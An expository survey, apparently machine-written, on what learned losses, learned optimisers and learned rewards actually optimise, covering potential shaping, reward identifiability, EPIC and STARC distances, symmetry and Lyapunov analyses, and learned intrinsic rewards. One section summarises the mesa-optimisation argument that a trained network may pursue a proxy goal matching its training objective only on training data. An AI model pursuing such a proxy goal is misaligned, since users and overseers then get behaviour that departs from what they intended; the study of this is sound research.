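# Interpreting Learned Objective Functions and Learned Optimisers

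## Learned objectives, learned optimisers and what it means to ask what they optimise

A learning rule, or update rule, is the procedure that uses data or experience to change a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. People write most learning rules by hand. In meta-learning, a second learning process finds all or part of the rule by trying variants and keeping those that train models well. Researchers hope to find rules that learn faster than hand-written ones, at least on tasks like those used in the search. But a person who writes a rule normally derives it from an objective, whereas a search produces a rule without such a derivation. Researchers then have to investigate what the rule optimises, or whether it optimises anything a person could write down.

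### Losses, rewards and gradient steps

A loss is a function that scores a model's output with one number, low when the output is good. For a model f that predicts a quantity y from an input x, a common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))². The gradient of the loss is the direction, in the space of all parameter settings, in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way,

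θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the step size, and then repeats the step many times.

Reinforcement learning deals with cases where nobody supplies the right answer. An agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a reward, which is just a number, after each action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. The usual objective is the expected return: the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because returns arrive late, many agents also learn a value function v(S), an estimate of the return still to come from state S. In temporal-difference learning, a classic way to do this, the agent builds a target

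G = R + γv(S′)

from the reward R that it has just received and its own estimate for the next state S′, and moves v(S) a little towards G. Building a target from a later prediction is bootstrapping. The gap G − v(S) is the prediction error.

Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are much alike except in the objective their designers chose. That objective is always a proxy, because an agent cannot differentiate its score in the environment directly. This makes the objective an obvious part of the algorithm to find by search.

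### An inner loop and an outer loop

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, give about as simple a working example as one could want. A student model has to fit a sine curve. In place of the squared error, the student descends the output of a small neural network M, which takes the true value y and the student's prediction f(x) and returns a number. Training M goes like this:

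1. Give the student random parameters θ, compute the learned loss M(y, f(x)) on some data, and take one gradient step to new parameters θ′.
2. Score the updated student with the ordinary squared error.
3. Work out how that score would change with the parameters of M. The chain rule gives the answer, because a different M would have pushed the student to a different θ′. Adjust M accordingly.
4. Repeat. At the end, freeze M and use it alone to train new students on new curves.

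The inner loop is the student's training under the current M. The outer loop changes M to improve that training, and the score in step 2, which people chose, is the meta-objective. M can look completely different from the squared error, as long as students trained on it end up with a low squared error. Bechtle and colleagues used this freedom in one experiment by adding to the outer score a penalty for the distance between the student's parameters and the best possible ones, which they already knew. The outer loop then produced a learned loss with a single smooth basin for a problem whose own loss surface lacks one, and this loss could train later students without access to the best parameters.

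In reinforcement learning the meta-objective is usually return. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the expected sum of an agent's returns from episode K to episode H of its training, averaged over a distribution of tasks. With K = 0 every episode counts, so the learned rule has to explore without giving up much return. A larger K leaves the first few episodes out of the sum, which allows riskier exploration. Most methods score the agent after only a few updates, because running a full training life for every adjustment of the rule takes too much computation when that life lasts thousands of episodes. Beck and colleagues call this a biased estimate of the performance people want. The score that shaped a learned rule may therefore differ from the one its designers had in mind.

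### What a search can find

Bechtle and colleagues classify the possibilities using one formula for updating the parameters θ, θ′ = h(θ, ∇L). A search can find L, a learned objective, or h, a learned optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. It can also find good starting values for θ while keeping a known update rule. Reinforcement learning has more components that can be learned. A search can find a useful intrinsic reward, which the agent computes internally and uses alongside or instead of the reward from the environment. It can also keep the form of the loss fixed and learn only the target G.

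Xu and colleagues took that last route. Their meta-network takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and outputs a target. They expected this to be more stable than learning a whole loss, because an update towards a target is less likely to diverge. They tested it on a game called Catch, in which a paddle on an 11-by-6 grid must meet a falling pellet. The inner loop received only three steps of experience at a time, too few to play perfectly by looking ahead. The agents reached perfect play anyway, and the researchers concluded that the meta-network had learned to bootstrap. That inference is sound, but the agents' performance doesn't show what formula the network computes.

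In the most extreme case, the search finds the entire update. In a design called RL², a recurrent network (one with a memory that carries over from step to step) receives states, actions and rewards. Its weights stay fixed while it adapts to a new task, so all the learning happens in its memory. Transformers that learn a task from examples in their prompt are similar.

Most of these searches use meta-gradients, meaning they differentiate through the inner training steps as in the sine example. Over long training runs, these gradients tend to vanish or explode, and they need a lot of memory. Evolution strategies avoid these problems by sampling many variants of the rule, running an inner loop with each, and shifting towards the variants that did well. However, their estimates are noisy and they need many more runs. When the rule consists of discrete symbols, as a short program does, researchers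 use genetic algorithms or random search.

A program is at least text, whereas a network is a set of numerical weights. Even the small learned loss of Bechtle and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, has 1,600 weights between those two layers alone, and none of them means anything on its own. The outer loop scored only what the students achieved, so nothing in the training favoured a rule that a person could read.

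### Three answers to one question

The question of what a learned rule optimises can refer to three things. The first is the meta-objective, the score that people chose and the outer loop improved. The second is the rule's implicit objective, a function that the rule can be shown to improve when it runs, whether or not anybody wrote it down. The third is the agent's goal, whatever the trained model pursues in its behaviour.

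These objectives can easily differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a maze task in which all the doors happen to be red during training, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things behave alike. Suppose we add a learned reward to this task. People want agents to find the exit, and the outer loop settles on rewarding the agent for each new room it enters, since agents that keep moving find exits sooner. The meta-objective is exits reached, the rule's implicit objective is new rooms entered, and the agent may simply have learned to approach red. In a maze with a large wing of empty rooms far from the exit, the agent can collect plenty of learned reward and never get out. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to approach red walks up to the furniture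 and does badly at both finding exits and entering new rooms. Someone who understood the learned reward perfectly would have foreseen the failure in the empty wing but not the one with the furniture.

The word "optimise" needs a restricted meaning, because in a loose sense everything optimises something. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap maximises the function that equals 1 whenever the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A function like this can be written for any update rule. An implicit objective is useful only if it is simpler than the rule and lets us predict what the rule will do in untested conditions. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, in effect defines learning as change that improves performance on some objective function, at least on average or in the long run, which distinguishes it from other kinds of change, such as wear and tear. Under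 this definition every learning rule has an objective, but the objective need not be unique or short.

A few lines of algebra sometimes reveal what an agent optimises. Gershman considers an agent that seeks positive surprise by maximising the discounted sum of its future prediction errors instead of its rewards. Each error adds the value estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the current one, so the estimates for later states cancel in the sum. This leaves V(s) − V̂(s), the true value of the starting state under the agent's policy minus the agent's estimate of it. As long as the estimate stays fixed, subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best, so the policy that maximises surprise also maximises ordinary value. If the estimate moves quickly, the equivalence fails. "When a reward or an update rule has a recoverable objective" covers results of this kind and the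 conditions under which an objective is recoverable at all.

### Selected by one objective, pursuing another

Hubinger and colleagues give the best-known reason to distinguish the agent's goal from the training objective. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition, and a trained network might too, if it runs its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*, "above"). They call the training process's objective the base objective and the objective of the network's own search the mesa-objective.

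They argue that training selects networks by output. The base optimiser keeps whichever parameters give a policy that scores well on the base objective, regardless of the mesa-objective that produced it. Any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in training will therefore do equally well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the point and stresses that it is not confined to reinforcement learning. A network that predicts the next word could also contain a search whose objective agrees with the training cost only on the training data.

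When should one expect a search inside the network in the first place? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total optimisation effort of training, N the number of distinct situations that each need their own policy, x the amount of search that the network does when it runs, and f(x) the training effort needed to build a searcher that strong. Training then favours the x that maximises

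(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training effort spent on ready-made habits has to be split across N kinds of situation, whereas a searcher can direct all its effort at the situation in front of it. One more unit of run-time search is therefore worth up to N units of training effort, so search has a greater advantage in more varied environments. The researchers who proposed this model admit that it rests on questionable simplifications. A bias towards simple networks also favours search, because a general maze-solver takes fewer words to describe than a long list of turns. Large capacity and a memory for intermediate results help too. However, gradient descent has to be able to reach the searcher through a series of networks that each improve on the last, and a penalty on computing time favours habits.

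A learned objective is more likely to differ from the training objective when both lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with reward for the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight behave identically. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but selecting agents by their behaviour does not use this information. Pursuing a proxy, such as button presses, also takes less computation, because the agent does not have to work out each time how its actions lead to what training rewards.

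The main objection is that few trained systems have turned out to contain an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theory rather than examples. They expected learned optimisers to appear mostly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and conceded that without a precise general definition of an optimiser, it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one. They also thought that training was more likely to produce a collection of heuristics than an optimiser wherever training uses far more computation than running the model does.

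The evidence has since improved somewhat. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without a built-in planner. It finds plans in the agent's internal values and shows that changing them changes the agent's behaviour. The process that forms these plans resembles a search from both ends at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism of planning in a recurrent network that plays the same game. I would not put too much weight on these results. Plans that steer behaviour are good evidence of search, but a plan alone does not identify the objective the search uses to rank it, and one puzzle game is a narrow base for claims about networks in general.

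Hubinger and colleagues exclude learned update rules from their main subject because the outer loop there has the explicit task of producing an optimiser. But the outer loop also selects rules by their results, so the argument about selection applies one level up. Many rules with different implicit objectives could earn the same meta-objective score. The objection is weaker for update rules, because an implicit objective is a mathematical property of what the rule does, and the rule need not represent it explicitly.

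### Ways of reading a learned rule

Plotting works when a rule has few inputs. A learned loss that takes only a true value and a prediction is a surface over two axes, so researchers can plot it next to the squared error and compare them. When a rule has more inputs, they can perturb one at a time, such as a single reward or value estimate, while holding the rest fixed, and record how the output changes. Both techniques take little compute, but neither shows how the rule behaves on inputs far from the ones tried.

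Probes are small models that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from another network's internal values or outputs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the Sokoban researchers then altered the plans they had found.

We can analyse a learned optimiser with a memory as a dynamical system whose state combines the parameters and the memory. We find the points where the system comes to rest and study how it moves near them. If we can also find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs, it helps to prove where the system settles and is a candidate for the implicit objective.

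Derivation starts from the rule's equations and works out what they improve, as Gershman did for the surprise-seeking agent. It gives the firmest answers, but it needs equations in a usable form, which a neural network does not provide. Symbolic distillation tries to solve this by fitting a short formula to the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can then apply derivation to the formula, but their conclusions hold for the original network only to the extent that the formula fits it.

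## When a reward or an update rule has a recoverable objective

In Gershman's surprise-seeking agent, the value estimates cancelled out of the sum, leaving only ordinary value. This is a special case of an older result that two reward functions can look completely different and still make the same policies optimal. A plot of a learned reward can therefore be very misleading. Update rules are harder to interpret because some have no objective to recover.

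### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. They start from a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and add its discounted difference to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a corridor runs from A to B to a goal, with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Shaping the reward with a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere makes the step from A to B earn 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the step from B to the goal earn 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The return from A is still 0.9, because 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) equals the original 0 + 0.9 × 1. But someone who saw only a plot of the two shaped rewards might wrongly conclude that the agent should go to B and avoid the goal.

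The agent can't exploit the 4.5 either. Stepping back from B to A gives a reward of −5, so a round trip earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If the designer had rewarded entering B with 4.5 and not penalised leaving, the best policy would be to move between A and B forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

The potentials cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends. The term for the last state fades with discounting, or is zero if the final state has zero potential. The term for the first state is −Φ(s₀), which no policy can affect because no policy chooses where it starts. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it multiplies every return by the same amount. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without assumptions about the environment,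 any other change can make a worse policy optimal. So an analyst who knows nothing about the environment can disregard only differences in shaping and scale.

Shaping does affect learning, though. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose initial action values come from the potential makes the same updates as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, and an outer loop that scores fast learning can select for it. As a result, a learned reward may consist largely of numbers that help the agent learn but don't affect which policy is best.

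### Which rewards data can tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study how much of a reward one could reconstruct from unlimited data of various kinds. They model a data source as a function from rewards to observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards also give the same result for whatever one wants to compute, such as an optimal policy.

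Shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a left room or a right room with equal probability. Replacing a reward of 1 in both rooms with 101 on the left and −99 on the right leaves the average unchanged, so every policy keeps the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. The term also covers any change to the reward for transitions that cannot happen.

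| Data, in unlimited supply | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Action values of a policy | S′-redistribution |
| Choices of an agent that takes better actions more often, in proportion to an exponential of their advantage | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
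| Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of trajectories | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |

The noisy comparisons do so well because the size of the gap between two fragments' returns can be inferred from how often people make mistakes. In the model, a person chooses the fragment with the higher return more reliably when the gap is larger. With a noise parameter of 1, the better fragment is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show only the order of the returns. That can be too little even for computing an optimal policy, because whether a safe, middling outcome is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst depends on how good the middling outcome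 is. However, the result requires people to make mistakes in exactly the assumed proportions, and Skalse and colleagues concede that real data is unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

Most of the other ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can matter a great deal if the dynamics change. In the example with two rooms, suppose that the action always leads to the right room after deployment. The two reward functions, which no demonstration could distinguish, now give this action rewards of 1 and −99. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics differ between training and deployment, data derived from action values places no constraint on the expected reward in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

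An analyst who has a trained reward network can query it on any input, so they don't lack data in this sense. The results are still useful to them as a list of differences that don't affect behaviour.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To compare rewards properly, one has to remove these differences first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with a measure called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. They replace each reward with a standard version,

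C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters inside the average stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping by Φ lowers the reward for every move out of s by Φ(s). It lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average undoes the effect. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes constants. Gleave and colleagues then compute the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions and take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. It runs from 0 to 1, and correlation takes care of scale.

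In a 3-by-3 grid, EPIC gave a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it that looked quite different. It gave 0.27 for two rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds but different ones when the agent can slip towards a cliff. Watching an agent trained in the grid where every move succeeds would not have revealed this difference.

EPIC also bounds the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If R is the true reward, an agent that optimises another reward loses at most 16K‖R‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ times the EPIC distance between the two rewards, where ‖R‖ measures the size of R and K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies use. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and a discount γ of 0.9, the worst-case factor in front of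 ‖R‖ is 6.4 million. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but it can be too loose to give a useful numerical limit on the loss.

The choice of sample can also hide a serious fault in a reward. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near an out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy, 0.00005 on those from an expert and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Another weakness is that EPIC's standard version averages over arbitrary pairs of states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative,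 DARD, takes the environment's dynamics into account.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One of their standard versions uses the value function V of any fixed policy:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that the action can lead to. In the corridor, take the policy that always moves forward. Under the original reward, V is 1 at B, so staying in B for a step comes out as 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Under the shaped reward, staying earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 and V is −4 at B, which gives −0.5 + 4 − 3.6, again −0.1. After this step one divides each reward by its size and measures an ordinary distance.

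A STARC distance is 0 exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC has neither property. It assigns a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that order all policies identically, and its own bound depends on the size of the reward values, which can be huge in an environment where the choice of policy hardly matters. Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

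However, I would treat STARC estimates in large environments with caution. In a simulated task with a robot arm, sampling gave a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and its own shaped version, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.7, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly despite being inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also requires invariance to shaping and addresses cases where few transitions are available.

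### Choosing a readable member of the class

A distance needs a reference reward, and people usually learn a reward because they don't have one. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) instead search for the shaping potential that makes the learned reward as simple as possible, then plot the result. They try minimising either the average size of the rewards, which favours many values near zero, or the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The potential is a small table or network fitted by gradient descent. The method only has to query the reward, so it works regardless of how the reward was trained.

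On a 10-by-10 grid, Jenner and Gleave hid a simple goal reward under three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and their simplification method recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from demonstrations or preference comparisons simplified much less well and stayed noisy. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became simpler but kept some noise. Shaped versions of the true reward simplified without leaving noise in the same task, so Jenner and Gleave infer that the leftover noise is real error in the learned reward. That seems right to me, and it means a failed simplification can be evidence of such error.

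The simplest member of the class may not be the reward someone had in mind. In the corridor, if we count only the two forward moves and keep the potential at 0 everywhere except B, the average size of the rewards is lowest when the potential at B is 1. The reward is then 0.9 for entering B and 0 for reaching the goal, so a reader who took the picture literally would think B was the goal. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise, so an agent trained on the original may learn a different policy from one trained on the simplified version.

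### The symmetry test for update rules

An update rule without memory that changes the parameters by a smooth function g(θ) can follow a gradient only if the Jacobian of g is symmetric. The Jacobian records how each component of the update responds to each parameter. If g = −∇L, its entries are the second derivatives of L with the sign flipped, and these don't depend on the order of differentiation. The converse also holds if g is defined on the whole parameter space. Integrating −g along any path from a reference point to θ then gives L(θ), up to a constant.

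The rule g(x, y) = (−y, x), which rotates two parameters, fails the test because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian, −1 and 1, are unequal. In very small steps, the parameters circle the origin. No loss can fall all the way round a circle, since it would have to be lower on returning to the starting point than it was at the start, so this rule has no objective. With steps of size α, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², and the parameters slowly spiral outwards. Someone who logged only x² + y² might mistake it for the objective, although its growth comes entirely from the step size.

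But a rule can fail the test and still improve some objective, because asymmetry only rules out plain gradient descent. With an inward pull added, the rule becomes g(x, y) = (−x − y, x − y). The off-diagonal entries are still −1 and 1, yet x² + y² falls steadily until the parameters reach the origin. Many ordinary optimisers that rescale each parameter's gradient separately fail the test for a similar reason.

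### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, the bootstrapping method described earlier, is the best-known rule of this kind. In the corridor, an average update moves the estimate v(A) in the direction 0.9v(B) − v(A) and moves v(B) in the direction 1 − v(B). The update of v(A) depends on v(B) with weight 0.9, but the update of v(B) doesn't depend on v(A). The Jacobian is therefore asymmetric, so no loss has this update as its gradient. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the general argument for linear value functions by assuming that such a loss exists and deriving a contradiction.

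The asymmetry arises because the target contains the agent's own estimate, which the rule treats as a constant. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) shows which term of the true gradient the rule leaves out. It also describes each update as a gradient step on the squared distance to a frozen target. The target then moves, so each step follows the gradient of a different loss.

The estimates in the corridor still settle at the correct values, 0.9 and 1. Under certain conditions, one can even name an objective. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) proves that if the agent moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s in the long run, the average update is exact gradient descent on a mixture of two errors, one in the values and one in the differences between successive values. Most tasks, including the one-way corridor, are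 not reversible in this sense. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) extends the idea to irreversible tasks with linear value functions, where the update is one part of a quadratic's gradient and leads to the same minimum along a different path.

Temporal difference learning can even fail to converge when it uses neural networks or data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) therefore analyses stability directly from the Jacobian of the update, which doesn't require an objective. If the Jacobian is negative definite, the update counteracts a displacement in any direction, so small steps bring the parameters closer to a fixed point.

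People have also been wrong about the objectives of rules they wrote themselves. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that should raise its return. The correct formula for the gradient of discounted return contains a factor that many implementations omit. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that without this factor the average update need not be the gradient of any function, and that on some tasks it drives the policy towards the worst possible one. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken this update for the gradient of discounted return, and treats it as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. If a widely used handwritten rule can lack an objective, there is little reason to expect a rule found by search to have one.

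### Rules with memory and Lyapunov functions

Most optimisers have a memory, so the same parameters can receive different updates at different times. The symmetry test therefore does not apply to the parameters alone, and one has to consider the parameters and the memory together. In momentum, the standard example, the optimiser stores a velocity v, moves the parameters by v, and changes v by −∇L(θ) − cv, where c acts like friction. The loss can rise for a while, as a ball does after rolling past the bottom of a bowl. But in the limit of small steps, L(θ) + ½‖v‖² never rises, because friction reduces it at the rate c‖v‖², so it is a Lyapunov function.

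A system with such a function cannot circle endlessly as the rotating rule does. If the function is also bounded below and the parameters stay bounded, the system must approach states where the function stops falling. For momentum, these states have zero velocity and zero gradient, so the optimiser settles at stationary points of L. The function does not determine which of these points the optimiser reaches or how soon, and a proof for infinitely small steps may not hold at the step sizes people use. Researchers have found such a function for Lion, an optimiser discovered by program search.

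A Lyapunov function is not unique, which limits how literally one can read it as the objective. For the rule with the inward pull, x² + y² always falls, but so does x² + 2y². The two functions have the same minimum but rank other points differently. For example, (0, 1) is better than (1.2, 0) under the first function and worse under the second. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, treat stable linear rules of this type. Their recipe for a Lyapunov function requires the analyst to pick a matrix. They picked the identity matrix for convenience, and another choice would have given another function.

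Shoji and colleagues' main theorem says that any rule whose small updates lower some loss L can be written as −M⁻¹∇L, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix that may vary across parameter space. This is natural gradient descent, or steepest descent under a different notion of distance. The result also covers rules that occasionally raise the loss, provided the loss averaged over a time window still falls. They take this as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. I think it is more of a warning for anyone trying to infer a rule's objective. The proof constructs M from the rule and the chosen loss, so it works equally well for every loss the rule lowers. Calling a rule natural gradient descent on L therefore means only that the rule lowers L.

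### An equivalence class, a bound or nothing

An analyst can at best recover a learned reward up to an equivalence class, so a claim about the reward is safe only if it holds for every member of that class. "The agent earns reward at B" is unsafe because it is true of the shaped corridor but false of the original. "From B, going to the goal is worth 1 more than staying forever" is safe in this respect because it is true of both, with returns of −4 and −5 in one case and 1 and 0 in the other. If a trusted reference reward exists, a distance such as STARC also bounds how much an agent would lose by optimising the learned reward instead.

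If an update rule has a symmetric Jacobian, the analyst can recover a loss up to a constant. A Lyapunov function usually supports claims about where training settles, but not about which of two unfinished models is better. If the rule can return to an earlier state after moving away from it, no function improves at every step, and the analyst can only describe what the rule does.

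## Learned intrinsic rewards in grid worlds

Potential shaping does not change the optimal policy, but a search for useful rewards need not be limited to such changes. An agent with a short lifetime or limited memory may never reach the optimal policy for the designer's reward, and it may score better on that reward if it learns from a different one. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) gives this as a reason to consider rewards that change the optimal policy. A learned reward can therefore differ from the designer's goal even when the search has worked perfectly.

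### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Take an agent, a set of rewards it could learn from, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward is

r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where the maximum runs over the rewards in the set and h is the history of an agent that learns from one of them in a randomly drawn environment. F is the meta-objective. The agent itself learns only from r.

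In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents ate too little.

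Some values in the best reward are hard to take literally. It also gave 1.0 for being thirsty just after a meal but only 0.5 for not being thirsty then, which would imply that thirst is desirable after eating. Singh and colleagues ignored these just-fed states when they calculated the thirst penalty because the states were so rare. Their rarity also meant that their values had little effect on which reward the search selected.

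The small penalties for hunger are also misleading. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties encourage exploration, because the agent's value estimates start near zero and anything it has tried soon has a lower estimate than anything it hasn't. An agent with different initial estimates would need different penalties.

The same paper shows how much a limited agent can gain from a well-chosen reward. A worm sits at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent can see it only when standing on it. When the agent eats the worm, it reappears in another corridor. The agent plans with a model built on the false assumption that it can see everything relevant, so it keeps expecting food where it has found food before. In 10,000 steps, it ate an average of 1.1 worms when it was rewarded only for eating, compared with 60.5 when it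 moved at random. With the best reward found, it ate 408.7. That reward weighted a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently almost seven times as heavily as eating.

### A reward network trained over whole lifetimes

Trying rewards one at a time works only when a few numbers describe each reward. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a recurrent network as the reward and trained it with meta-gradients. A lifetime in their set-up begins with a randomly initialised agent and lasts for many episodes. Training runs as follows:

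1. Draw a task and give a new agent random policy parameters.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps. The reward network reads the history of the lifetime so far, including the environment's rewards and the ends of episodes, and outputs one number per step.
3. Update the policy to increase the sum of these numbers within an episode. The agent does not learn from the environment's reward directly.
4. After five such updates, differentiate through them and adjust the reward network to increase the lifetime return, G = Σγᵗrₜ₊₁, where r is the environment's reward and the sum runs over all steps of the lifetime.
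5. When the lifetime ends, discard the policy, keep the reward network and start again.

Scoring after so few updates introduces bias. To reduce this bias, a second network estimates the environment reward still to come, and the outer loop adds this estimate to the observed rewards.

The term "lifetime return" is slightly misleading because, with a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value. Three hundred steps can cover many short episodes, but the longest lifetimes in the study run to 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each. In practice, the meta-objective gives most weight to rewards in the next few hundred steps.

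### Four environments with known solutions

Zheng and colleagues designed each environment so that a good reward would have to contain a particular kind of knowledge.

| Environment | Rules | Lifetime | What the reward should encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal lies somewhere in four rooms and stays there for the lifetime | 200 episodes of up to 100 steps | Searching unvisited places, then returning to the goal |
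| Random ABC | Object A pays between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, C between 0 and 0.5, all fixed for the lifetime | 50 episodes of up to 10 steps | Avoiding B, trying A and C, then keeping to the better one |
| Key-Box | Boxes A, B and C pay as above but need a key; all positions change every episode | 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps | Fetching the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C pay 1 and −1 and swap every 250 episodes; B pays −0.5 | 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps | Switching quickly after a swap |

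Random ABC shows why the reward network has to be scored over more than one episode. The average reward is 0 at A and 0.25 at C, so an agent with a single episode should go to C. An agent that tries both and keeps the better one gets about 0.40 per episode from then on. When Zheng and colleagues scored the reward network by episode return alone, it did worse in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC, because a bad first visit to A lowered its score even if the visit was informative. A version of the network without memory, which saw only the current step, also did much worse.

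### Comparisons with exploration bonuses and transferred policies

Zheng and colleagues then trained new agents with the finished reward. For comparison, they trained other agents on the environment's reward, either alone or with a hand-designed bonus. One bonus is larger for states the agent has visited less often. Another, called ICM, is larger for outcomes a learned model predicts badly. The paper reports the results as learning curves averaged over 30 runs, without a table of scores.

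In Empty Rooms, agents learned faster from the learned reward than from the environment's reward or the visit-count bonus. In Random ABC, agents with the learned reward came close to a hand-written strategy that visits A, then C, then the better of the two. Key-Box has more than 3 billion states. Agents trained on the environment's reward never learned to open a box there, but the learned reward led to near-optimal exploration. In Non-stationary ABC, agents with the learned reward recovered faster after a swap.

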